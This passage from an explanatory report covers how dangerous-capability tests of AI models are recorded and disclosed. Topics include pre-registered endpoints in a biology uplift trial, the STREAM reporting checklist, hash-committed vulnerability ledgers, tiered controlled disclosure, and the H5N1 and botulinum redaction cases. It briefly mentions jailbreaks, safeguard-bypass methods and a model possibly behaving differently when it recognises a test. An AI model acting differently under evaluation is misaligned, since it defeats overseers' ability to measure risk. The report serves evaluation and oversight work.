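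The record should give an interval for each rate and state which sources of variation it covers, because otherwise a chance difference can look like a real one. Ten runs over the same 50 questions show how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not whether another 50 questions would be harder. An interval that covers only the variation between runs will be too narrow for a claim about the subject as a whole. A simple interval with a clear explanation is far better than none. A more elaborate statistical method often measures the uncertainty more precisely, as NIST, the US government's standards institute, showed using results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

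### Endpoints fixed in advance

A *deviation* is any departure from the testers' original plan. Deviations are often harmless, but testers who change the plan after seeing the results can find a success in almost any data. The most important part of the plan is the *primary endpoint*, the one result that will decide the main question.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, show how much can depend on it. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Before the trial began, they registered their primary endpoint, which was completion of three core tasks. They later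 reported several other results as well:

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Primary endpoint |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary, not statistically significant |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among participants with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | Secondary, statistically significant |
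| Success on a typical task | 1.4 times as likely | – | Estimated after the trial |

A team that chose its headline after seeing the results could have reported no benefit, a significant benefit or a 1.4-fold benefit from the same trial. Choosing this way also raises the risk of reporting a chance result as a benefit. If AI gave no help and researchers ran eight independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they would find at least one "significant" benefit about 34% of the time. Hong and colleagues compared four individual tasks in two overlapping groups of participants, so their risk was lower than 34% but still above 5%.

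The 1.4-fold estimate comes from a reasonable exploratory analysis. Too few people finished the core tasks for the primary endpoint to reveal much, so Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all five tasks. But the estimate's 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the researchers' statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. AI might therefore have made success on a typical task about a quarter less likely, or more than doubled its likelihood. The researchers clearly label the analysis as post hoc. A threat assessment that quoted "1.4 times" without the label or the interval would present a tentative estimate as an established finding.

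The 5.2% and 6.6% success rates also don't prove that AI gives novices no uplift. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Fixing the endpoint in advance prevents researchers from choosing the answer afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the trial is large enough to detect an effect.

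Hong and colleagues also changed some of their rules, including the pass mark for producing virus, which they lowered after the trial to a fifth of its original level. They did so before the people analysing the results knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group. Readers can judge this only because the paper reports both the change and its timing.

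The set of models behind the label "with AI" changed too, as participants gained access to GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 during the last few weeks of the trial. The trial also can't show how much a 2026 model would help.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM turns many of these fields into a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
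|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test had and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which model version the testers used and with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
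| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if there is a human baseline and others only if there isn't.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller level. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that meets only the minimum gets half a point for that criterion. McCaslin and colleagues introduced the half-points to recognise incomplete but honest efforts, but they consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. The information must also be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test, since readers might never find them.

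Developers may black out parts of a sample question and leave out other sensitive details, such as methods for bypassing safeguards. To receive credit for the missing details, they must confirm that they gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement about them. This protects the details, but the public then depends on the reviewer's diligence. A statement that the reviewer received the prompts would be much weaker evidence than a statement that the reviewer read them and thinks a skilled attacker would do no better.

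STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes its faults, so a high score doesn't mean the model is safe or the test was good. The standard also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for uplift trials or *red-teaming*, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

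### Three company reports from 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators used it to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven.

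Reporting on individual tests was worse. Counting criteria that were at least partly met, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. All three companies used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures, but none gave both human scores and confidence intervals. Google DeepMind left out the human scores, and the other two left out the confidence intervals.

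The missing details changed what readers would conclude. The o3 report used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of the o3 report would have seen no progress between the two models, probably because the easier version could no longer distinguish them.

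Reed and colleagues also added human scores to the Gemini results. The model outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But according to a note on the chart, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. This makes the model look better than it should, which is why a baseline entry has to include any differences between the humans' test and the model's.

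No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may have withheld the first two because a sample question could contain hazardous details and elicitation methods may have commercial value. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for omitting the third, because a company can publish a threshold without revealing any questions.

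These results do not describe the whole industry. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, all published before STREAM existed. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but some of the judgements remain subjective. No one appears to have published a STREAM assessment of reports from 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a newer audit of public reporting, but that audit covers AI benchmarks in general.

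### Government guidance

The AAIMES Network's guidance on what evaluators should share, which the Canadian government published, is less detailed than STREAM but broader, applying to any evaluator and any kind of test. It asks evaluators to give details of the model and method, and to state the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest. It also advises evaluators who use an AI model for marking to say how far people checked the marks.

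NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a more specialised draft, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft is limited to automated benchmarks, but it covers the whole process, from choosing and running a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, whereas the Canadian guidance is also meant for policymakers and consumers. Both documents are voluntary.

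Neither fits the most dramatic demonstrations very well. Palisade's self-replication test and Anthropic's exploit tests involved *agents*, systems that use tools over many steps. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a companion guide to automated tests, excludes agent tests and red-teaming. It says many of its practices still apply to agents and refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol for the rest. Someone recording a hacking test would therefore have to combine several documents and add a field for human help.

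### Cost and exposure

Developers may object that these records take too much time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden low, and they provide a three-page template. When they wrote sample answers, they found a few sentences were enough for many criteria. But they were judging their own standard, and better evidence is scarce. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reports, calls for studies that measure both the effort of reporting and how well readers understand the result.

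Keeping a full record takes less work than it may appear to, because much of the work is in the test itself. A team that can't afford to recruit experts for a baseline can still write "no human baseline, because recruitment would have cost too much". Other fields, such as the model version and the number of discarded runs, take seconds to note during the test but may be impossible to recover a year later.

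The other objection is that records reveal what is in the test. This is a serious problem for questions, answers, prompts and jailbreaks, which testers may have to show only to approved reviewers. It hardly applies to the number of refusals or the date on which testers settled on the endpoint. When the questions are dangerous, the AAIMES Network suggests describing how the evaluators created and checked them, possibly with made-up examples.

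### A sample record

The record below is for an invented test of whether an AI model called Heron 2 can write school timetables. The model's safeguard is a privacy filter that blocks some requests containing pupils' names.

| Field | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 2 can write a timetable without clashes. Fixed on 2 March, before testing: a success rate of 60% or more without the filter supports the claim, and one below 40% counts against it. | Yes |
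| Model and safeguards | Heron 2, version of 20 February, identical to the released model except that half the runs had no filter. | Yes |
| Task and relevance | One timetable for each of 60 invented schools. Tests planning under many constraints, but not coping with changes during the year. | One sample school. The rest stay private so that models can't train on them. |
| Scaffold and elicitation | A spreadsheet tool, one attempt and 30 minutes per school. Testers chose the prompt using ten practice schools. | Yes |
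| Human help | A tester restarted the spreadsheet in one run without the filter, which counts as a failure. | Yes |
| Runs without the filter | 60 runs: 42 successes, 18 failures, no refusals. | Yes |
| Runs with the filter | 60 runs: 33 successes, 15 failures, 12 refusals. | Yes |
| Scoring | A program checked for clashes. A teacher with no ties to the developer checked 12 timetables, without knowing which runs had used the filter, and agreed with the program on all of them. | Yes, except the teacher's name |
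| Baseline | Ten paid school administrators had three hours for one school each, and eight succeeded. | Yes |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson intervals across all runs: 57–80% without the filter, 42–67% with it, 49–94% for the administrators. | Yes |
| Deviations | No timetable was possible for one school. Testers replaced it and repeated its runs. | Yes |
| Raw logs | The testing team and a university each keep a full copy for five years, including the discarded runs. | The holders' names, but not the logs |

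The result supports the claim under the rule fixed on 2 March, though not firmly, because the interval extends below 60%. It is not evidence that Heron 2 is better than the administrators. With the filter on, the success rate fell from 70% to 55%, but it was 69% among the 48 requests that Heron 2 accepted. The filter therefore seems to have blocked requests without making the model worse at timetables. Someone who saw only the 55% figure might have mistaken the refusals for a lack of ability.

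In a test of hazardous biology, the testers would probably have to withhold most of the task, the prompts and any method of bypassing the safeguards. They could usually still publish the claim, the counts, the intervals and the deviations, which would give an attacker little practical help.

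## Publishing a hash first and the details later

Testers who have to keep a report secret for a time can publish a *hash commitment*, a short digest computed from the report. When the report comes out, anyone can check it against the digest to confirm that the testers didn't rewrite it. Anthropic has done this since April 2026 for software flaws that its models found.

### How a commitment works

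A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called its digest. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different digest. A commitment takes four steps:

1. The testers write the report, *m*.
2. They generate a long random value, *r*, and keep both secret.
3. They publish the digest c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, applied to the report and the random value together.
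4. Later they publish *m* and *r*. Anyone can then compute H(m, r) and see whether it equals *c*.

A commitment is *binding* if the testers can't swap the document for another with the same digest. Matching documents must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but a good hash function makes them practically impossible to find. Before publishing anything, the testers could generate many variants of a modest report and a dramatic one until a variant of one matches a variant of the other. For a digest of *n* bits, this takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 attempts. With 224 bits, that is about 5 × 10³³, far more than any computer could manage.

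A commitment is *hiding* if outsiders can't work out the document from the digest. They can't run the function backwards, but they can guess a document, hash it and compare the result with the digest. Suppose a company commits to a one-line report that names a program, a type of flaw and a severity level, and doesn't include a random value. With 1,000 programs, 50 types and four levels, there are 200,000 possible reports, and an ordinary computer could try them all in about a second. A random value of 128 bits multiplies the number of guesses by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the document stays hidden even if it contains only "yes" or "no".

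The testers have to keep the exact file as well as the random value, since one extra space would change the digest.

### When to publish the details

A hash commitment is of little use unless its authors later publish the document. For software flaws, the timing follows a custom called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the program's maintainers privately, gives them time to repair it and then publishes the details. As Anthropic described the convention in May 2026, the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair if the maintainers repair the flaw sooner.

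A deadline keeps maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely, but a rigid one can expose users before a fix is ready. In 2015, Google published a flaw under its 90-day rule before Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

AI has since made long deadlines harder to defend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic announced shorter limits on 16 November 2026, and that Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, is also shortening its own:

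| Finder | Time from private report to publication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Project Zero, until February 2027 | 90 days |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No fixed limit by default |

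ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's reason, which is that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". Secrecy protects users less if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected to Project Zero's change, arguing that overworked maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

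Shorter deadlines also let outsiders check a commitment sooner. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company plans to wait 30 days after a repair, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details. The details of a serious flaw could therefore stay sealed for 60 days rather than 135, though Anthropic may grant extensions. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the time limits open-ended because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to resolve. If OpenAI published digests under that policy, there would be no date by which it had to reveal the details behind them.

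### The 15 digests of April 2026

When Carlini and colleagues announced Claude Mythos Preview's results, they acknowledged that withholding so many details made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published 15 digests, seven of written reports and eight of *proofs of concept*, which are programs or files that demonstrate a flaw. The flaws were in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and software for running virtual machines. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each digest with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

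Their description of the method includes no random value. This probably did little harm, because an outsider would have to guess every character of a detailed report or a working program. They also wrote that they were relying on the difficulty of working back from a digest to its document, and that swapping documents was impossible "for similar reasons". This is a small technical mistake, because preventing a swap requires the stronger property that nobody can find any two documents with the same digest. The function they used, SHA-3, is designed to have both properties, so the commitments are still sound.

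It is unclear whether Anthropic has revealed the details behind any of the 15 hashes. The post still displayed all of them in mid-July, and no outsider appears to have published a check of any of them. Outsiders can't tell which are overdue, because the 135 days run from the date Anthropic privately reported each flaw, and it did not give those dates. If Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the post, 7 April, the last deadline would have been 20 August. But it was still reporting some of them, so some deadlines may be later. Listing the latest disclosure date beside each hash would have let readers see which were overdue.

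Anthropic has since published details of flaws that resemble some of those in the April post, but a resemblance is not enough to match a flaw to a digest. For example, Carlini and colleagues described one of the 15 documents as a report on a critical flaw, made public that day, that let attackers bypass certificate checks. Anthropic's later list includes serious certificate flaws in two cryptography libraries, Botan and wolfSSL, and either might fit. Confirming a match would require the original document. The documents published with the later list can't be used for this because Anthropic used a different format and a longer digest for them.

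### The public ledger

That later list is a ledger that Anthropic (2026) publishes on a dashboard launched in May. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, each with a 512-bit SHA-3 digest of one finding. Anthropic reveals a finding in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The digest and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
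| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and the committed document |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an entry by downloading the committed document, computing its digest and comparing it with the one in the ledger. The document has a fixed layout so that stray spaces or reordered fields can't change the digest. It contains the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate digest of the proof of concept. Anthropic lists no random value among the fields, so here too the secrecy depends on how hard the text is to guess.

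The dates are weaker evidence than the digests. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the digest or first listed it, so an entry dated 1 March doesn't prove that the document existed on 1 March. An earlier version of the page apparently promised more. In a fragment copied by the aggregator ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic said it published each digest "immediately" once an outside firm had validated the finding.

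Outsiders can establish that a claim was public by a certain date by keeping copies. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a public security mailing list on 23 May, quoted the dashboard's first totals of 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. The message is independent evidence that Anthropic was claiming those totals by then. Anyone who saved the full ledger that day would have similar evidence for every digest in it.

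Published outside checks have covered the ledger's dates and totals, not its digests. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were still sealed after the 90-day deadline. Garrity also noticed that the ledger left out the FreeBSD flaw from the April post, which several companies had tried to find with other models. Anthropic had added it by November. Garrity complained that the disclosure policy contradicted itself, since it promised details after 90 days or a repair, "whichever comes first", but also a 45-day wait after a repair. Anthropic may have meant to publish a short notice first and full technical details later, but the policy didn't make this clear.

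A later VulnCheck article reported that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so the stated publication dates of findings did not match the days they actually appeared. The article also found that the dashboard's separate lists of advisories had fewer entries than the main ledger. These faults make it harder to tell whether Anthropic is meeting its deadlines, though they don't break any commitment.

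Anthropic had missed some of these deadlines by November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was giving maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws already past the 90-day limit. On 1 January 2027 it would start publishing those still unfixed, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*.

### What an opened commitment proves

A digest proves that whoever published it had a particular file at the time. Carlini and colleagues say plainly that it proves nothing about the contents, and that the files "could be empty". A claim supported only by a sealed digest is therefore still "asserted" on the scale for grading claims. Opening the commitment gives outsiders something to test, but it doesn't settle every question:

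| Claim | What the opened document adds | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had the report by a certain date | Proof, if an outsider saved the digest by then | Nothing more |
| The flaw is real | Instructions for checking | A successful check, or the maintainers' confirmation |
| The flaw is serious | The ratings given before publication | The maintainers' own assessment |
| An AI system found it | Almost nothing | Transcripts and a list of any human help |

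The last row matters most for a threat assessment. Anthropic's list of fields for the committed document does not include the model's name, the prompts, the number of runs or any human help. The dashboard's totals combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models. Even if Anthropic opened all 7,349 entries and every flaw proved real, outsiders could not use them to show that Mythos Preview found a given flaw, or that it found flaws more often than an older model would have.

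Anthropic could fix much of this by also publishing hashes of the full reproduction record and the transcripts. Outsiders would still have to trust that the transcripts were genuine when the company hashed them, but it could not change them later to answer a critic without the hashes failing to match.

Publishing a hash first works better for judgements that people might be tempted to revise. When an outside security firm changes its severity rating for a flaw, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the one in the committed document. Readers can see whether the flaw was rated "critical" only after it attracted attention. Committing to a trial's primary endpoint before the results are in would give the same protection.

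A commitment can also help settle who found something first. Garrity found several entries in which a repair seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainers. In a similar case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. A digest published before the repair would prove that Anthropic already had its report. A "date committed" from Anthropic's own records can't prove this, because the company could have written the report after seeing the repair.

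### Opening only the good ones

An organisation can abuse commitments by making many and opening only those that turn out well. Suppose a company publishes digests of 100 reports of suspected flaws from its model, scattered across several web pages, and only 20 of the flaws prove real. If it opens those 20 and doesn't mention the rest, the model appears to have been right every time. Each opened document matches its digest, so recomputing the digests would not reveal the omission.

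The remedy is to put every commitment on a permanent public list. Readers would then see that only 20 of 100 entries had been opened, and could ask what happened to the rest. The April post does this on a small scale, because anyone can count how many of its 15 digests have not been opened.

Anthropic promises never to remove a digest from the ledger. If it retracts a finding, discovers that the flaw was already known or edits the document, it marks the old entry as withdrawn. If two entries turn out to describe the same flaw, it marks one as a duplicate. For example, three of the dashboard's totals fell in the November update, and Anthropic explained that it had found many duplicates among its reported findings and had stopped counting them.

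These rules have gaps. When Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the digest and the commitment date, so they can't tell a false alarm from a corrected typo. If a large share of entries were withdrawn, readers would have reason to be suspicious but still wouldn't know what went wrong. To check the promise to keep every digest, outsiders have to compare the current ledger with saved copies.

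A developer can also select which findings to commit to. Anthropic's ledger covers findings that it has reported or plans to report, but by November its models had produced 37,966 candidates, about five times the number of entries. Leaving out unchecked candidates is reasonable because maintainers don't want thousands of doubtful reports, but it means the ledger can't be used to calculate how often the models are right. For that, Anthropic would have to commit to every candidate, or to a random sample, before anyone had checked which were real.

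### Software flaws and biological details

Delayed publication suits software flaws because maintainers can fix them. Once users have installed the patch, a description of the flaw is of little use to attackers but still lets outsiders check the original claim. However, many users install patches late, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a patch can itself lead attackers to the flaw, so Anthropic waits before giving full details. Many flaws may also still be unpatched when their deadline arrives. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported (12%).

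Hazardous biological details have no equivalent of a software update. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is as dangerous after 135 days as on the first day, and a vaccine or treatment, if anyone developed one, would take far longer to reach everyone at risk. No deadline would make it safe to publish the document, so the public could never check it against its digest. Jailbreaks fall between software flaws and biological details, because a developer can block a method on its own servers but can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

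Testers can still use commitments for the harmless parts of a biological test by hashing the success rule, the results and the hazardous material separately, then revealing only the first two. Each part would need its own secret random value, added before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could discover the number of successes in 60 runs by hashing all 61 possible answers.

A reviewer who received the file containing the hazardous part in confidence could recompute its digest and report whether it matched the public one. A match would show that the reviewer had seen the file the testers committed to, but the public would have to rely on the reviewer's judgement of what was in it.

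## Redaction and restricted access when details stay dangerous

Hazardous biological details don't become safe after 30 or 90 days, so testers who hold them need a lasting arrangement instead of a disclosure deadline. The usual one is *controlled disclosure*, in which named reviewers see the sensitive material under confidentiality and the public gets a summary. Someone has to decide what the summary includes, who may see the rest and how much readers of the summary alone should trust the claim. An association of AI companies and a group of Oxford researchers have each proposed rules for this. Biologists have faced the same decisions with a flu virus, a toxin and protein-design software.

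### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the contents of a biological test among three audiences in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The tiers reflect its members' early thinking after discussions with experts.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general field, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations |
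| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and intermediaries | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results and the elicitation methods |
| Private | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or government security bodies | Specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private test sets |

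Eight of the 18 items on the Forum's list can move to another tier depending on the results. For example, the Forum says evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if the test reveals a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also recommends naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix it. It doesn't explain which rule applies when a public model has such a weakness.

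Elicitation methods ended up in the trusted tier because experts disagreed about publishing them. Many wanted them public to help readers interpret a score, but the methods could also help people misuse a model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, though readers still couldn't judge how well the testers had done it.

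The Forum also places the detailed methods of uplift studies in the trusted tier, or even the private one. This seems too strict if read literally. For example, Hong and colleagues published the endpoint and rule changes of their trial with laboratory novices, and none of these details would help anyone make a virus.

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may instead publish little beyond an overall risk level. This difference makes sense for the model's answers, because a model that failed the test has produced little worth hiding, but it makes less sense for the questions and answer key, which are hazardous either way. It also means that the public gets the least evidence for the most alarming results, sometimes only a risk rating of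 "high".

The Forum also treats proprietary methods much like hazardous ones, and lists proprietary concerns among its reasons for keeping training data private.

### The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims instead of information. In May 2026 they proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a list of claims from anyone submitting a paper on the safety of an advanced model. For each claim, the authors would state its scope, the evidence needed to check it, the main uncertainties and the level of access they want:

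| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase misuse or other risks | Prompts, code, marking rules, model version, and the data or a substitute for it | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary with reasons for each redaction to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
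| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why no reviewer can see the evidence | Background only |

The main rule, in the last column, is that a claim has to weaken as access to the evidence narrows. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling". A company could still mention that a restricted test found nothing worrying, but it couldn't cite that test as proof that its model is below a danger threshold.

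The proposal is aimed mainly at reassuring claims, but it would also cover alarming ones. Its rules would apply to any paper that reports a test of biological uplift, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the test found. The rules limit what readers may infer from a paper, but withholding the evidence for a warning doesn't make the danger less likely. An official who reads a restricted warning about a severe danger may reasonably act on it while still recording it as "asserted".

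Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented model. Its developer claims that the model stays below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on 2,400 private prompts. The panel reads the prompts and scores, finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, and publishes three caveats:

- The AI model that marked the answers disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.
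- The testers didn't give the model a scaffold.
- They didn't check whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

If the 8% held for the whole set, about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt, which could determine whether a model close to the threshold crosses it. The developer's summary might have left all of this out. The invented paper also claims that refusals on a public set of questions rose from 71% to 94%. Anyone can check that claim without a panel by rerunning the test. Outsiders can't inspect the developer's 90 days of uneventful monitoring, so it counts only as background.

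The panel would have five to seven members, mostly staff of government AI institutes and academics without ties to the company. They would read the material in a secure environment that logs access, keep no copies and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, and they would begin with at most five papers per review cycle. At first, then, the panel would see only a small part of the field's sensitive evidence.

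### Who decides, and who checks

The two schemes use similar levels of access but differ on who controls them:

| | Frontier Model Forum | NeurIPS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tier | The organisation reporting the test | The authors ask, reviewers check and the panel can overrule them |
| Default | Withhold unless wider sharing is clearly safe | Publish unless release would be risky |
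| What secrecy costs the claimant | Nothing stated | A weaker claim and a visible label on the paper |
| Response to unjustified secrecy | None stated | A request for revision, a weaker claim or rejection |
| What it covers | Biological tests, wherever published | Papers submitted to one conference |

Under the Forum's tiers, a company that calls a poor test "sensitive" risks nothing, because nobody outside has to agree. Under the NeurIPS proposal, the panel would look at the material and could rule it safe to publish. Nobody could check restricted evidence this way, since by definition no reviewer sees it. The proposal therefore stops companies from using claims that rest on restricted evidence, so they gain nothing by exaggerating the hazard to avoid review.

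In the first year, however, the conference would only add questions to its submission checklist, and ordinary reviewers would have to judge from the authors' written reasons. A bigger limitation is that companies can publish elsewhere. Anthropic self-published its account of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign and its results for Claude Mythos Preview, so a conference rule would not have applied to either. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but threat assessments also rely heavily on system cards and misuse reports, whose writers can apply right-scaling without a conference rule.

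### Bird flu: redaction recommended, then reversed

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. The board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let others make such a virus. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, only selected scientists would have received the full details. Board members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012) that the potential harm was of "unusually high magnitude".

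By the end of March 2012 the board had changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The change was largely due to new information. The researchers had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, clarified important points and rewritten their papers. The majority now thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The editor of *Science*, which was to publish Fouchier's paper, promised that the new version would make clear that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, from the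 news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The six dissenters disagreed about the facts as well as the policy. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and that his paper would directly enable misuse. All 18 voting members had the same manuscript and briefings, yet split two to one on how dangerous it was. If one company employee decides alone whether a detail is hazardous, a colleague might well decide the opposite.

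The board's original plan also lacked a way to deliver the full papers to those who needed them. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board learned redaction was not feasible, partly because export-control rules meant publishing all of the methods and results or none. NSABB did not list this among its reasons, but both the majority and the minority saw a critical need for a mechanism to share sensitive findings selectively. Even after the vote, the Dutch government delayed publication by using export controls to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Both papers came out later in 2012.

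AI evaluators can avoid part of this problem by arranging the confidential channel before they test. If they wait until they have an alarming result, they may have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### Botulinum "type H": a threat that shrank

The following year, researchers did publish a redacted paper. Botulinum toxin, which some bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins matched to the toxin's type. In *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum* (2013), Barash and Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick baby made a toxin that no available antitoxin could neutralise. They called it type H, the first new type in over 40 years. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let the team leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, as KNKX (2014) reported.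 The journal normally requires authors to deposit such sequences in a public database.

A commentary in the journal stated that a committee representing the US government had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had talked to Arnon but had not seen or approved the manuscripts, or recommended withholding the sequence. Readers who relied on the commentary would have thought the claim had received an outside review that never took place. Similarly, a statement that "government experts were consulted" about an AI test is worth little unless it specifies what they read.

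The Californian team's strain went to other laboratories that the government had cleared to handle dangerous agents. A team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin tested its toxin against antitoxins in mice and nerve cells, and reported in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (Maslanka, Luquez and colleagues, 2015) that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. Tauxe, a CDC scientist, compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife in an interview with Connecticut Public (2014). The part that does the damage resembles type F, but the "handle", which the immune system recognises, is very similar to type A.

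| Date | Event | What a threat assessment could state |
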